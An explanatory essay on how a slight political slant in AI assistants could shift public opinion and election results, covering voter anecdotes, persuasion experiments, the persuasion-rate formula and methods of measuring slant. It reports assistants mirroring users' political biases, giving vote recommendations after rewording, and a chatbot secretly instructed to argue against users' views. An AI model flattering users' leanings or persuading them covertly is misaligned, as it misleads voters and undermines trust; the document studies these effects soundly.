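# Estimating how far a slight political slant in AI assistants shifts public opinion

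## Why a slight slant in an assistant might matter

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. People use assistants to write letters, plan meals and answer questions, some of them political, such as what a ballot measure would do, where a candidate stands on immigration, or whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. If the answers lean slightly to one political side, everyone who asks is exposed to the same lean. How far this shifts the opinions and votes of a whole population is hard to measure, because the effect on any one person is likely to be small.

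A slight slant can be hard to see. Suppose someone asks whether a city should raise its minimum wage. One assistant might answer, "A higher minimum wage raises pay for many low-paid workers, though some employers respond by cutting hours." Another might answer, "A higher minimum wage leads some employers to cut hours, though it raises pay for many low-paid workers." The answers contain the same two facts and differ only in which one gets the main clause. Neither answer alone is evidence of slant, since one fact has to come first. Slant is a systematic tendency for answers to favour one political side, measured against a stated neutral point. An assistant would have a slant if it put the pay rise first in nine answers out of ten and similarly favoured the same side on rent control and policing.

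### Voters and assistants before the 2026 midterms

Before the November 2026 US midterm congressional elections, some voters were using AI assistants to prepare. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes several of them. A Los Angeles Democrat photographed a ballot with dozens of local contests and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude made no recommendation at first, but when the voter asked for well-regarded progressive groups and strategic options, it advised backing the incumbent mayor. A Republican in Atlanta asked ChatGPT which primary candidate was the most libertarian and got a name after rewording the question. A Baltimore Democrat who had spent about 20 hours researching the previous ballot spent one hour on this one.

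According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), users mainly asked Claude for information, such as how to register or where candidates stood on an issue, but they were much more likely to ask for help choosing in judicial races and ballot measures. Voters interviewed for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) also relied on chatbots for lower offices that get little news coverage. Voters in such contests have little other information to offset a small difference in emphasis in a chatbot's answer.

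### Two opposed intuitions

People worry about a slight slant because small shifts in opinion can decide close elections. In an election where a million voters split 502,000 to 498,000, the trailing candidate would win if 2,001 of the leader's voters switched sides. A nudge that raised every voter's chance of choosing the trailing candidate by a quarter of a percentage point would move about 2,500 votes, enough to change the result. Neither the voters nor their friends would be able to detect such a small change in the voters' thinking.

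Voters meet thousands of small nudges during a campaign, but most come from different places and push in different directions, so a conservative uncle and a liberal newspaper roughly offset each other. An assistant's slant isn't offset this way, because one model answers millions of people and a few companies make the models that most people use. This argument weakens if those companies' models lean in different directions. Outsiders also have trouble checking for slant. Rafael Batista, a behavioural researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose the sources behind an answer, which makes it hard to know what biases shape the result.

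A slant can also arise unintentionally. The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Campaign strategists have noticed and begun to publish material in formats that chatbots favour, such as bullet points.

A bias can change people's views without their noticing it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment in which 1,506 people spent five minutes writing about social media with AI suggestions that leaned one way. Their beliefs shifted by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% of them detected the bias. Because the researchers built in the bias deliberately, the size of the shift is a poor guide to an ordinary assistant's effect, and the low detection rate is the more relevant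 finding.

A slight slant might reach few voters, however, because most people rarely discuss politics with an assistant. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that only 8% of US adults were using chatbots for that purpose in October 2026. If the nudge in the calculation above reached 80,000 of the million voters instead of all of them, it would have to raise each one's chance of choosing the trailing candidate by about 3.1 percentage points, more than twelve times as much, to move the same 2,500 votes.

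Those who do ask have other sources, and many have made up their minds. In *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, Druckman (2022) reviews evidence that people rarely change their choice in prominent campaigns, such as presidential ones, and that attitudes people hold with certainty are harder to shift. The second point is less secure, because Druckman also cites experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty in which arguments persuaded people regardless of how important or extreme their attitudes were.

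The way assistants respond to their users is a further reason for doubt. The Los Angeles voter asked for progressive sources and the Atlanta voter asked for a libertarian, and each got what they asked for. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies persuasion by AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI tends to mirror users' biases. Mirroring may well harden opinions on both sides, but because it pushes Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, it shifts overall opinion much less than a slant that pushes everyone the same way.

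### How researchers measure an effect

Choosing between these intuitions requires measuring the effect, but the obvious methods fail. Asking users whether an assistant changed their minds does not work, because they cannot report a nudge they did not notice. Comparing users with non-users is little better, because the two groups may differ in age, education or interest in politics, and so might have voted differently anyway.

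A randomised experiment removes this second difficulty. The researcher randomly assigns people to a treatment, such as a slanted answer, or a control condition, such as a neutral one. The groups differ only by chance at the start, so if they later differ by more than chance can explain, the treatment must be the cause.

In a survey experiment, people see the message as part of a questionnaire because a researcher assigned them to it. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), for example, Democrats and Republicans answered questions about their party, ideology and trust in AI, then picked a political issue and described their position on it. The researchers randomly assigned them to different conversations with a chatbot and questioned them again afterwards. They randomised separately within each party and level of trust so that the groups would match on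 both. This design gives researchers close control, but its weakness is that participants have agreed to pay attention to something they might never have looked for.

A field experiment randomly assigns people to different treatments while they use a product or medium as they normally would, over days or months. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is one of the few field experiments with an AI chatbot, and its participants were registered voters from three US states. Field experiments come closer to real life, but they cost more, and some participants drop out or ignore the treatment.

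A natural experiment compares people whose exposure differs because of an event unrelated to their opinions. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* used the dates of state primaries in this way. In eight states that voted in May 2026, the political share of Claude conversations rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May. It barely changed in 22 states with later primaries, which makes a nationwide trend an unlikely explanation. The comparison has a typical flaw. Web searches about primaries had already risen in the eight states by April, so April was not a clean baseline and the estimate is probably too low. This comparison measured use of an assistant, but the same logic applies to votes.

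Studies measure opinion on different scales, such as 0 to 100 or 1 to 7, so researchers compare results by converting them to standard deviations (SDs). The SD is the typical spread of answers in a population. If people rate a policy from 0 to 100 and their answers typically lie about 25 points from the average, the SD is about 25, and a treatment that moves the average by 2.5 points has an effect of about 0.1 SD.

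Every estimate also carries chance error, which researchers express as a confidence interval. If they repeated a study many times, 95 in 100 of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. Suppose 1,000 people read a slanted answer, 1,000 read a neutral one, and about half of each group then supports some policy. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups extends about 4.4 percentage points either way, so the study couldn't reliably detect the quarter of a point that decided the imaginary election. Making the interval ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many people, and even with 100,000 in each group it extends 0.44 points either way. A finding of "no significant effect" in an experiment of ordinary size therefore doesn't rule out an effect that could decide a close race.

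### Three bodies of research

Search engines raised the same worry before assistants did. A search engine has to put some page first, users mostly click near the top, and few of them wonder about the order. In the 2010s psychologists began to test the effect of this with mock search engines. They gave participants the same pages about two candidates in different orders and asked about voting preferences before and after the search. This closely resembles the case of the two minimum-wage answers, because only the order changes. But the experimenters often tilted the rankings heavily, and they often used candidates the participants hardly knew.

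Economists have studied how votes in real elections changed when a partisan channel or newspaper became available in some places and not in others. They need these large natural experiments because audiences choose their news, and if readers pick a paper they already agree with, comparing them with non-readers is a poor way to measure its influence. Druckman cites work on US newspapers that found little evidence that owners or reporters drove the slant, though papers whose owners stood to gain from television deregulation in 1996 did skew their coverage of it. People probably choose assistants less for their politics. The West Virginia voter whom NPR followed through an hours-long talk about the ballot also used ChatGPT for meal planning and job hunting. Someone who chose an assistant for such reasons may meet a slant that they would have avoided in a newspaper.

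The third literature, which has grown quickly, studies language models directly. In the largest experiment that Bengio and colleagues list, with 76,977 participants, conversations with AI models moved opinions on policy issues by 12 percentage points. Rand credits the facts and clear explanations that the models produce. However, most such trials measure instructed persuasion, in which researchers tell the assistant to change the user's mind. The concern here is default slant, the lean an assistant shows when nobody has told it to favour a side, and results for instructed persuasion do not carry over to default slant without further evidence. Bengio and colleagues add that evidence from real-world settings remains limited, and that some theoretical work and simulations suggest that the cost of distribution and the difficulty of persuasion limit the impact.

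### Receiving a message and accepting it

A message can fail to change someone's mind because it never arrived, or because it arrived and the person rejected it. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, modelled opinion change as these two steps, with citizens exposed to two opposing flows of messages whose relative strength varies over time. John Zaller, an American political scientist, developed the idea in a 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, as the receive-accept-sample model. For a single message it comes down to a multiplication:

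chance of a change of mind = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

The model also makes claims about who receives a message and who accepts it, which the one-page summary *John Zaller's RAS Model* sets out as axioms. The more engaged people are with an issue, the more likely they are to encounter and understand messages about it. People resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to see the conflict. In an invented example, a person who ignores politics has a 10% chance of receiving a message and a 50% chance of then accepting it, or 5% overall. A committed opponent has chances of 90% and 5%, or 4.5% overall. Someone in between, with chances of 50% and 30%, has a 15% chance overall and is the easiest to persuade.

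Slant in an assistant is an unusual case under this scheme. Reception is rare across the population but almost certain for anyone who photographs a ballot and asks about it. People resist a message only if they notice that it comes from the other side, and the minimum-wage answers give almost no sign of that. So the sceptics could be right that few people receive the slant, and the worriers could also be right that those few accept it readily.

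Zaller's two steps, reception and acceptance, have held up better than his claim that politically aware people are more likely to resist messages that go against their leanings. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested both steps on Canada's 1988 election, which turned on a free trade agreement with the United States, using interviews with 3,609 voters over the 47 days of the campaign. Reception went largely as Zaller predicted. Of the most politically aware third, 65% knew where the parties stood, against 30% of the least aware third, and voters' own leanings made no difference. Acceptance didn't fit his prediction, because voters' opinions followed their leanings no more closely among the aware than among the unaware. One intense campaign isn't enough to reject a general theory, though Dobrzynska and Blais note that a study of thirteen other cases found much the same. It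 seems wise to keep multiplying the reception rate by the acceptance rate, and to take acceptance rates from experiments without assuming in advance which voters resist.

In Zaller's Receive-Accept-Sample model, people answer a survey question by averaging over whatever reasons come to mind at that moment, and recent ones come to mind most easily. Experiments that survey people right after a conversation with an assistant may therefore measure the effect of a fresh argument that will fade within a week.

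A shift in opinion may not produce an equal shift in votes. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) looked back on his book after twenty years and judged its core model still sound, but thought it had understated the importance of opinions that leaders cannot easily shape, such as hatred of taxes. He was also troubled by Gabriel Lenz's finding that party supporters readily adopt their leaders' positions on major issues, then give those positions little weight when choosing a candidate. If people also give little weight to opinions they pick up from an assistant, a measured shift in opinion will overstate the shift in votes.

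## Stating the quantity to be estimated

Before collecting any data, an analyst has to choose a counterfactual (the situation to compare with the actual one), a population, an outcome and a date, because "the effect of slant" can mean many different quantities. Two analysts could study the same left-leaning assistant and both be right, even if one reports that it moved opinion by 2 percentage points and the other by 0.1 points. The first might have measured what users thought of rent control an hour after they asked the assistant about it, and the second how a whole state voted months later.

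It also helps to distinguish an assistant's slant, which is a property of its answers, from its influence, which is the change in the people who read them. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, point out that the two "need not move together". They compared 31 language models with US legislators, judges and voters, and found that the models' apparently small overall leaning was the net result of extreme views in opposite directions on different topics. In their experiment, people who discussed an issue with a chatbot became up to 5 percentage points more likely to express its position. A model with an average slant near zero can therefore still move its users left on one issue and right on another, while a heavily slanted model has no influence on political opinion if nobody asks it about politics.

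### The counterfactual

An analyst can compare voters' actual opinions with the opinions the same voters would hold if they used a neutral assistant, no assistant, or whatever they would otherwise have used, such as a search engine or a social media feed. The choice of comparison can reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

The effect of a slanted source can change direction depending on what it is compared with. In *Does the Media Matter?*, Gerber, Karlan and Bergan (2009) report an experiment run before Virginia's 2005 election for governor. They took households that received neither of the Washington area's two main papers and randomly gave some a free ten-week subscription to the left-leaning Washington Post, some the right-leaning Washington Times, and the rest nothing. Among people who said they had voted, the Post raised support for the Democrat by 11.2 percentage points compared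 with no paper, and the Times raised it by 7.4. Compared with the Post, the Times therefore shifted support 3.8 points towards the Republican.

The second figure could easily be due to chance, because the sample was too small to detect a gap of less than 8.6 points between the papers. The reversal is still plausible, because both papers covered the war casualties and political controversies that were hurting Republicans that autumn. Gerber and colleagues suggest that this shared coverage may have mattered more than the papers' slant.

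Only a comparison between a slanted assistant and a neutral one isolates the effect of slant. Comparing a slanted assistant with no assistant also includes the effect of everything else the assistant supplies, such as accurate facts that happen to help one side. But people disagree about what a neutral assistant would be, and Aldahoul and colleagues argue that political neutrality is not well defined. The estimate therefore depends on which assistant is treated as neutral.

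Comparing assistants with the source people would otherwise have used is more relevant to judging whether they are good or bad for public debate. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, argues that when people turn to chatbots instead of scrolling a feed, AI moves what they read towards better sources and away from the polarising fringe. Suppose a candidate would get 50% of the vote if people used a neutral assistant, 50.3% if they used the real one and 51% if they used the feed. The real assistant then raises the candidate's share by 0.3 points compared with the neutral assistant, but lowers it by 0.7 points compared with the feed.

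This alternative source is hard to define because it can have its own slant. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) compares the political leanings of results from four search engines with those of answers from Copilot and ChatGPT before elections in the European Union and the United States. *Search or Chat?* (2026) randomly assigned people to learn about a debated topic with a search engine or a chatbot. That design would suit the comparison well, but the study's main outcomes were the range of arguments people knew and how critically they reasoned.

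The effect of adding a slant can also differ from the effect of removing it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched the feed algorithm of the social network X on for some users and off for others. Switching it on moved political opinions in a conservative direction over seven weeks, but switching it off had no comparable effect. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, explains that users went on following accounts they had found through the algorithm. The parallel with assistants is loose, because using one doesn't leave people with a list of followed accounts. Still, the shift in opinion that a slant has caused so far may not equal the shift that correcting it would reverse.

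### The population, the outcome and the date

The estimated effect tends to be larger when the population is defined more narrowly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, researchers secretly instructed a chatbot to argue against each participant's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The intention-to-treat effect, which is the average across everyone assigned to that chatbot, was a 0.034 SD shift in attitudes. Assignment raised the share of people who met such an argument by 51 percentage points, and dividing by that increase gives 0.068 SD for those reached. Neither figure describes an electorate, because the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. Similarly, *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) estimates that the channel raised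 the Republican vote share in 2000 by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in towns that carried it and by 0.15 to 0.2 points nationwide.

The outcome can be an attitude to an issue, a preference for a candidate, turnout or the vote itself, and an effect on one is a poor guide to the effect on another. The Virginia newspapers shifted votes but had no significant effect on people's political attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which AI models argued for real petitions. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Attitudes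 moved mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while signing rose mainly among existing supporters. The models were instructed to persuade, and signing a petition is not voting, but the pattern suggests that an assistant could change turnout among sympathisers without changing anyone's mind, an effect that a study of attitudes would miss.

The measurement date matters because effects fade and sometimes because exposure continues. In Virginia, neither paper changed turnout in 2005, but turnout in 2006 was 2.8 percentage points higher among households that had received one, a borderline statistically significant result. By then about 17% of the Post group had subscribed, so the 2006 figure reflects longer exposure as well as the passage of time.

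For a slight default slant, a useful quantity to estimate is one party's actual share of all votes cast on election day minus the share it would have won if the assistants people use had been at the stated neutral point but otherwise identical. No experiment has measured this difference directly, so an analyst has to combine estimates of its parts.

### The chain from one answer to an electorate

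The parts multiply together:

population shift = share of voters exposed × exposures per exposed voter × effect per exposure at the given slant × part that survives until the vote

The first and last terms are fractions, the second is a count over the whole campaign, and the third is in percentage points or SDs. The first two terms correspond to Zaller's reception and the third to his acceptance. The third term has to use the same counterfactual as the target. A trial that compares a slanted answer with a conversation about gardening measures the combined effect of information and slant, so its result should not be used in a chain that estimates the effect of slant alone. The phrase "at the given slant" is there because scaling down a result from a more heavily slanted trial requires an assumption about how the effect grows with the slant.

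The chain is a shortcut for a sum. If N is the number of voters, b the effect of one exposure on one voter and s the part of it that survives until the vote, then the exact expression is

population shift = (1/N) × the sum of b × s over every exposure of every voter

Replacing this sum by a product of averages is safe only if the terms are unrelated, but the most exposed voters may be the hardest to move. The stealth experiment's researchers note that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably more engaged and more settled in their views than average.

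Suppose half of the exposed voters get nine political answers each, and each answer moves them by 0.02 points. The other half get one answer each, and it moves them by 0.10 points. The first half moves by 9 × 0.02 = 0.18 points and the second by 0.10, so the average shift is 0.14 points. Multiplying the average number of answers (5) by the average response per answer (0.06 points) gives 0.30 points, more than twice the true average.

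The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. Here the covariance is −0.16. Running the chain separately for each group and adding the results corrects the error, as does averaging the effect over exposures instead of over voters. Nine tenths of the answers in the example go to people who barely respond, so an answer moves its reader by 0.028 points on average, and five times that is 0.14. Multiplying averages can also give too small a figure, for example if undecided voters in a judicial race ask most often because they are undecided.

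Multiplying by the number of exposures also assumes that the ninth answer moves a voter as much as the first. The stealth experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Participants were ranked by how many openings for persuasion their earlier conversations offered. The top third had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their attitudes moved no more. The estimates are imprecise, and the top third may also have been harder to persuade. Still, assuming that every exposure has the same effect looks more like setting an upper limit than making a neutral assumption.

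### The persuasion rate

Economists who study slanted news usually summarise its effect as a persuasion rate. Among people whom a message reaches and who are not already on its side, this is the share whom it wins over. DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced the measure, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, used it to compare studies of voters, consumers and donors. The formula is

f = (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

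T is a treatment group, such as towns that receive a channel, and C is a control group. The shares of each group that show the behaviour of interest, such as voting for a party, are y_T and y_C. The shares that receive the message are e_T and e_C. The share that would show the behaviour if there were no message is y_0.

Suppose the message reaches 25% of the treatment group and 5% of the control group, a difference of 20 points. Support for the party is 50.5% in the treatment group and 50% in the control group. Dividing 0.005 by 0.20 gives 0.025, so support rose by 2.5 points among the extra people reached. Half of them would have supported the party anyway (y_0 = 0.5), so only the other half could be persuaded. Dividing 0.025 by 1 − y_0, which is also 0.5, gives a persuasion rate of 5%.

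Researchers rarely observe y_0 and usually substitute y_C. This works if the message reached few people in the control group or had a small effect. In the example, exposure had already raised the control group's support slightly, so the exact y_0 is 49.875%. Using y_0 instead of y_C lowers f only from 5% to 4.99%.

The two divisions can turn a small shift into a high rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine mailers that raise turnout by 1 percentage point. If only 10% of voters received one and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%. To find the effect on a population, an analyst has to multiply f by the share of people reached and by the share not already persuaded. In the first example, 5% × 20% × 0.5 gives the original shift of half a percentage point.

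Reading f as a literal share of people requires further assumptions. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) shows that when people differ, f need not be the persuasion rate of any actual group, and that its usual approximation can exceed 100%. This is because the first fraction describes people whose exposure changed, while 1 − y_0 describes everyone. For example, if half of a population already supports a policy, and a message reaches only people who do not yet support it and persuades 60% of them, the formula divides 60% by 0.5 and gives 120%.

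Jun and Lee also derive limits on the rate for the whole population, assuming that the message dissuades nobody. The lower limit is (y_T − y_C) / (1 − y_C), or 1% in the example above. If exposure figures come from a separate survey, as they often do, the upper limit falls below 100% only when the share of the treatment group that was exposed is larger than the share showing the behaviour. Here 25% is less than 50.5%, so the rate for the whole population could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. The 5% applies to the people reached, and only if they were as likely as everyone else to show the behaviour without the message.

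The assumption that nobody moves away from the message is doubtful in politics. A reader who detects a slant may react against it, and the formula then measures the people persuaded minus those driven away. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) shows that if such backlash occurs and the average effect is not negative, ratios of this kind give only a lower limit on persuasion.

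The formula also needs a correction for turnout, because a party's share of votes cast differs from its share of the population. DellaVigna and Kaplan derive a version that counts non-voters among the people a message can win over. With the 56% turnout in their data, the correction lowers the persuasion rate by about a quarter.

### Converting between units

Chains often mix results in SDs with results in percentage points. One can convert between them by assuming that opinions lie on a continuous scale and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that people support a policy if their opinion is above some threshold. A small shift toward support moves the people just below the threshold above it. Their share of the population is the shift in SDs times the height of the curve at the threshold. When half of people support the policy, the threshold is at the curve's peak, where the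 height is about 0.4, so a shift of 0.01 SD changes support by about 0.4 percentage points.

The rule overstates the effect when support is lopsided, because fewer people stand near the threshold. A shift of 0.01 SD changes support by about 0.28 points when support is at 80%, and by 0.18 points at 90%. The rule also overstates large shifts, since a full SD from an even split moves support by 34 points, not 40 as the rule implies. It fails where opinion does not follow a bell curve. For example, if a country has two hostile camps and few people in between, a shift in the average changes hardly any votes.

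The stealth experiment can be used to check the rule, because its researchers also recoded one of their questions, on a basic income of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote. For the 0.034 SD effect, the rule predicts a shift of 1.4 percentage points, and they found 1 point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, for which the normal curve predicts about 14 points, but they found 21. The gap might arise because the SDs came from an index of three questions and the points from only one of them, or because the recoding counted neutral answers as votes against, so a small move from neutral towards support could count as a whole vote. An error of this size is tolerable in a rough chain of estimates, provided the analyst uses the rule only to convert a change in attitude into a change in support for the same thing, and not into a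 change in turnout or in votes for a candidate.

All these conversions concern a shift in the average, not a change in spread. If half of a population sits at 40 on a 100-point scale and half at 60, and the two halves polarise to 35 and 65, the average stays at 50 while the SD grows from 10 to 15. The mirroring that Rand describes could produce such polarisation with no average slant. This is a realistic possibility, since the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's answers depended on who was asking. In that study, 160 users put the same election questions to their own accounts with the assistant's memory switched on and off.

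The average political position can also move while hostility between the parties stays the same. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports this result for the X experiment, where opinions shifted but affective polarisation, the dislike partisans feel for the other side, did not. A central outcome in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* was how partisans felt about each other, and a change in those feelings does not show whether the average political position moved.

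A change in the spread of opinion can still alter a vote. If opinion is normally distributed and support is 59.9%, widening the spread by a tenth around the same average lowers support to 59.0%, because more people fall below the threshold. The same widening has no effect when opinion is evenly split.

When voters switch sides, the margin changes by twice as much as the vote share. If 1,000 people in an electorate of a million move from one candidate to the other, the gainer's share rises by 0.1 points and the margin changes by 0.2. A new voter changes the margin by only one vote, because the other side loses nothing. In the earlier example of a 502,000 to 498,000 split, the trailing candidate needed 2,001 switchers but would need 4,001 new voters. Researchers cannot always tell how much of an effect came from each group. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in a later chapter quoted in Nyhan's *The Fox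 News effect*, estimated that new voters accounted for anything from a sixth to all of Fox News's impact.

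## Measuring an assistant's slant

To estimate the effect of a slant, an analyst first needs to measure its size, which requires a scale and a zero point. Long before AI assistants existed, researchers who studied the news took a scale from Congress, where voting records and election results order politicians from left to right. They then looked for the politician whose speeches most resembled a newspaper's reporting.

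### Scales borrowed from Congress

In *A Measure of Media Bias* (2005), Groseclose and Milyo placed 20 US news outlets on the scale that Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal campaign group, uses to rate legislators' votes. A higher score means a more liberal record. They searched the Congressional Record from 1993 to 2002 for mentions of 200 think tanks and policy groups, and noted the ADA score of each member of Congress who cited one. Then they counted citations of the same groups in news stories, leaving out editorials and any citation that criticised the group or gave it a political label. An outlet's score is that of a hypothetical legislator who would cite the groups in the same proportions.

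The model behind this is

probability that a speaker with score x cites group j = exp(a_j + b_j x) / (sum of exp(a_k + b_k x) over all groups k)

Here a_j is the group's general appeal, such as a reputation for good research, and b_j is how much its appeal grows as the speaker becomes more liberal. The estimate of b was 0.038 for the Brookings Institution and 0.026 for the American Enterprise Institute. A legislator ten points more liberal than another therefore has e^0.12, or about 1.13, times the odds of citing Brookings rather than the American Enterprise Institute. Legislators' known scores determine the estimates of a and b, which are then used with an outlet's citations to estimate its unknown x.

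Groseclose and Milyo set the zero point at the average score in Congress from 1995 to 1999. They weighted senators by state population and added imaginary liberal members for Washington, D.C., which has no voting members. This put the centrist voter at 50.1, with 18 of the 20 outlets to the left. They also tried 54.0, the average for the more liberal Congresses of 1975 to 1994. Eighteen outlets were still left of centre, but Fox News' *Special Report* fell from fifth most centrist to fifteenth. Moving the zero point doesn't change the outlets' left-to-right order, but it changes how slanted each one looks. Groseclose and Milyo accept that by a worldwide standard nearly all of the outlets might count as right of centre.

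The main criticism is that reporters and legislators don't choose whom to cite in the same way. Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, points out that reporters also look for technical expertise. If more of the recognised experts work at left-of-centre institutes, even reporters with no political preference will cite those institutes more often than Congress does. Groseclose and Milyo had anticipated this and controlled for think tank quality, which moved the average outlet's score by less than three points. Nyhan doubts these controls because they put the Family Research Council, a conservative campaign group, in the same category as the RAND Corporation. The same problem arises with assistants that search the web, because left-leaning sources under an answer could reflect either slant or a preference for expertise.

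Economists later measured slant by the phrases a news outlet uses rather than the think tanks it cites. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) starts from examples such as the names for the federal tax on inherited wealth. In Congress in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", and the more conservative Washington Times used it only 1.3 times as often.

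To build an index from many such phrases, Gentzkow and Shapiro counted every two- and three-word phrase in that year's Congressional Record. They dropped phrases that were too rare or too common in newspapers, and used a chi-squared test, which compares actual counts with those expected if both parties spoke alike, to pick the 1,000 most partisan ones. As a measure of each legislator's ideology they took George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the legislator's district or state. For each phrase p, they fitted a line with intercept a_p and slope b_p that relates this vote share to the phrase's share of the legislator's partisan phrases. A newspaper whose phrase shares are f_p then gets the score

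ŷ = (sum of b_p × (f_p − a_p)) / (sum of b_p²)

Suppose a phrase makes up 1.0% of the partisan phrases used by legislators from places where Bush won 50% of the vote, and 1.2% where he won 60%. If it makes up 1.1% of a newspaper's partisan phrases, then on this phrase alone the newspaper looks like a legislator from a place where Bush won 55%. The formula averages such estimates over all 1,000 phrases, giving more weight to phrases whose frequency changes more with Bush's vote share.

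This index has no neutral point. Gentzkow and Shapiro say that it compares newspapers with one another but not with "unbiased" reporting. It is also noisy. When they applied it to legislators, whose ideology they knew, its correlation with ideology was 0.61, so ideology explained 37% of the variation (0.61 squared) and noise the other 63%. Subject matter can also distort a newspaper's score. They had to exclude the Chicago Defender, which scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average largely because it often printed "African American", a phrase typical of liberal legislators.

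Nyhan prefers the phrase index to the think-tank method, but the two agree poorly. Across the six outlets that both covered, their correlation was 0.36. It rose to 0.94 without the Wall Street Journal and fell to −0.90 without the Washington Times, which both methods clearly rate as conservative.

The phrase method is easy to apply to assistants, but it has the same problem with the zero point. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) compared the wording of thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, all written by language models, with two-word terms that each party favours in Congress. Every conversational model's wording was closer to the Democrats'. But a model that Rozado had trained to be right-wing sounded only slightly Republican, while its left-wing counterpart sounded strongly Democratic. Rozado suggests that Democratic terms such as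 "health insurance" may be more common in everyday language than Republican ones such as "fiscal year". If so, ordinary English would score as left-leaning, and the method would be better at ranking assistants than at measuring how far each is from neutral.

### Tests designed for assistants

Researchers can give an assistant a questionnaire, which they cannot do with a newspaper. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to six leading models. One was the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz whose makers chose its midpoint arbitrarily. Another consisted of 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, for which they had Democrats' and Republicans' answers. The natural zero point for these questions is an answer equally close to both parties' answers. The models' answers were closer to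 the Democrats' on 57% to 63% of the questions, and on 75% to 82% of the most partisan ones.

Questionnaires take little effort to run and make models easy to compare, but few users ask an assistant to fill one out. A model's answers may also differ from its behavior in a more concrete task. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites work by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

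Developers prefer to test whole answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test in which a model receives pairs of prompts on the same topic from opposite sides. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, then asking it to argue that the Act weakens healthcare. Another model then grades whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused. A model that wrote three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly. Fortune (2025) lists even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet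 4.6.

This test detects unequal service, such as a worse essay for conservatives than for liberals. It largely misses default slant, because each prompt already specifies a side. A model could argue both sides of the Affordable Care Act equally well on request and still put one side first whenever someone asks whether the law has worked. The grades also depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude's grades seemed to depend more on comparable substance and presentation than GPT-5's did for the same pairs. Gaps of two or three points between the leading models therefore mean little. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment that there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias.

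OpenAI varies the slant of the question instead. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models*, the company wrote 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from liberal to conservative. It graded the answers for five faults, such as stating political opinions as the model's own or dismissing the user's view. OpenAI also found bias in fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses. That figure is so low partly because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If 0.5% of responses were political, roughly the share in Claude conversations during the May primaries, 0.01% of all responses would equal 2% of the political ones.

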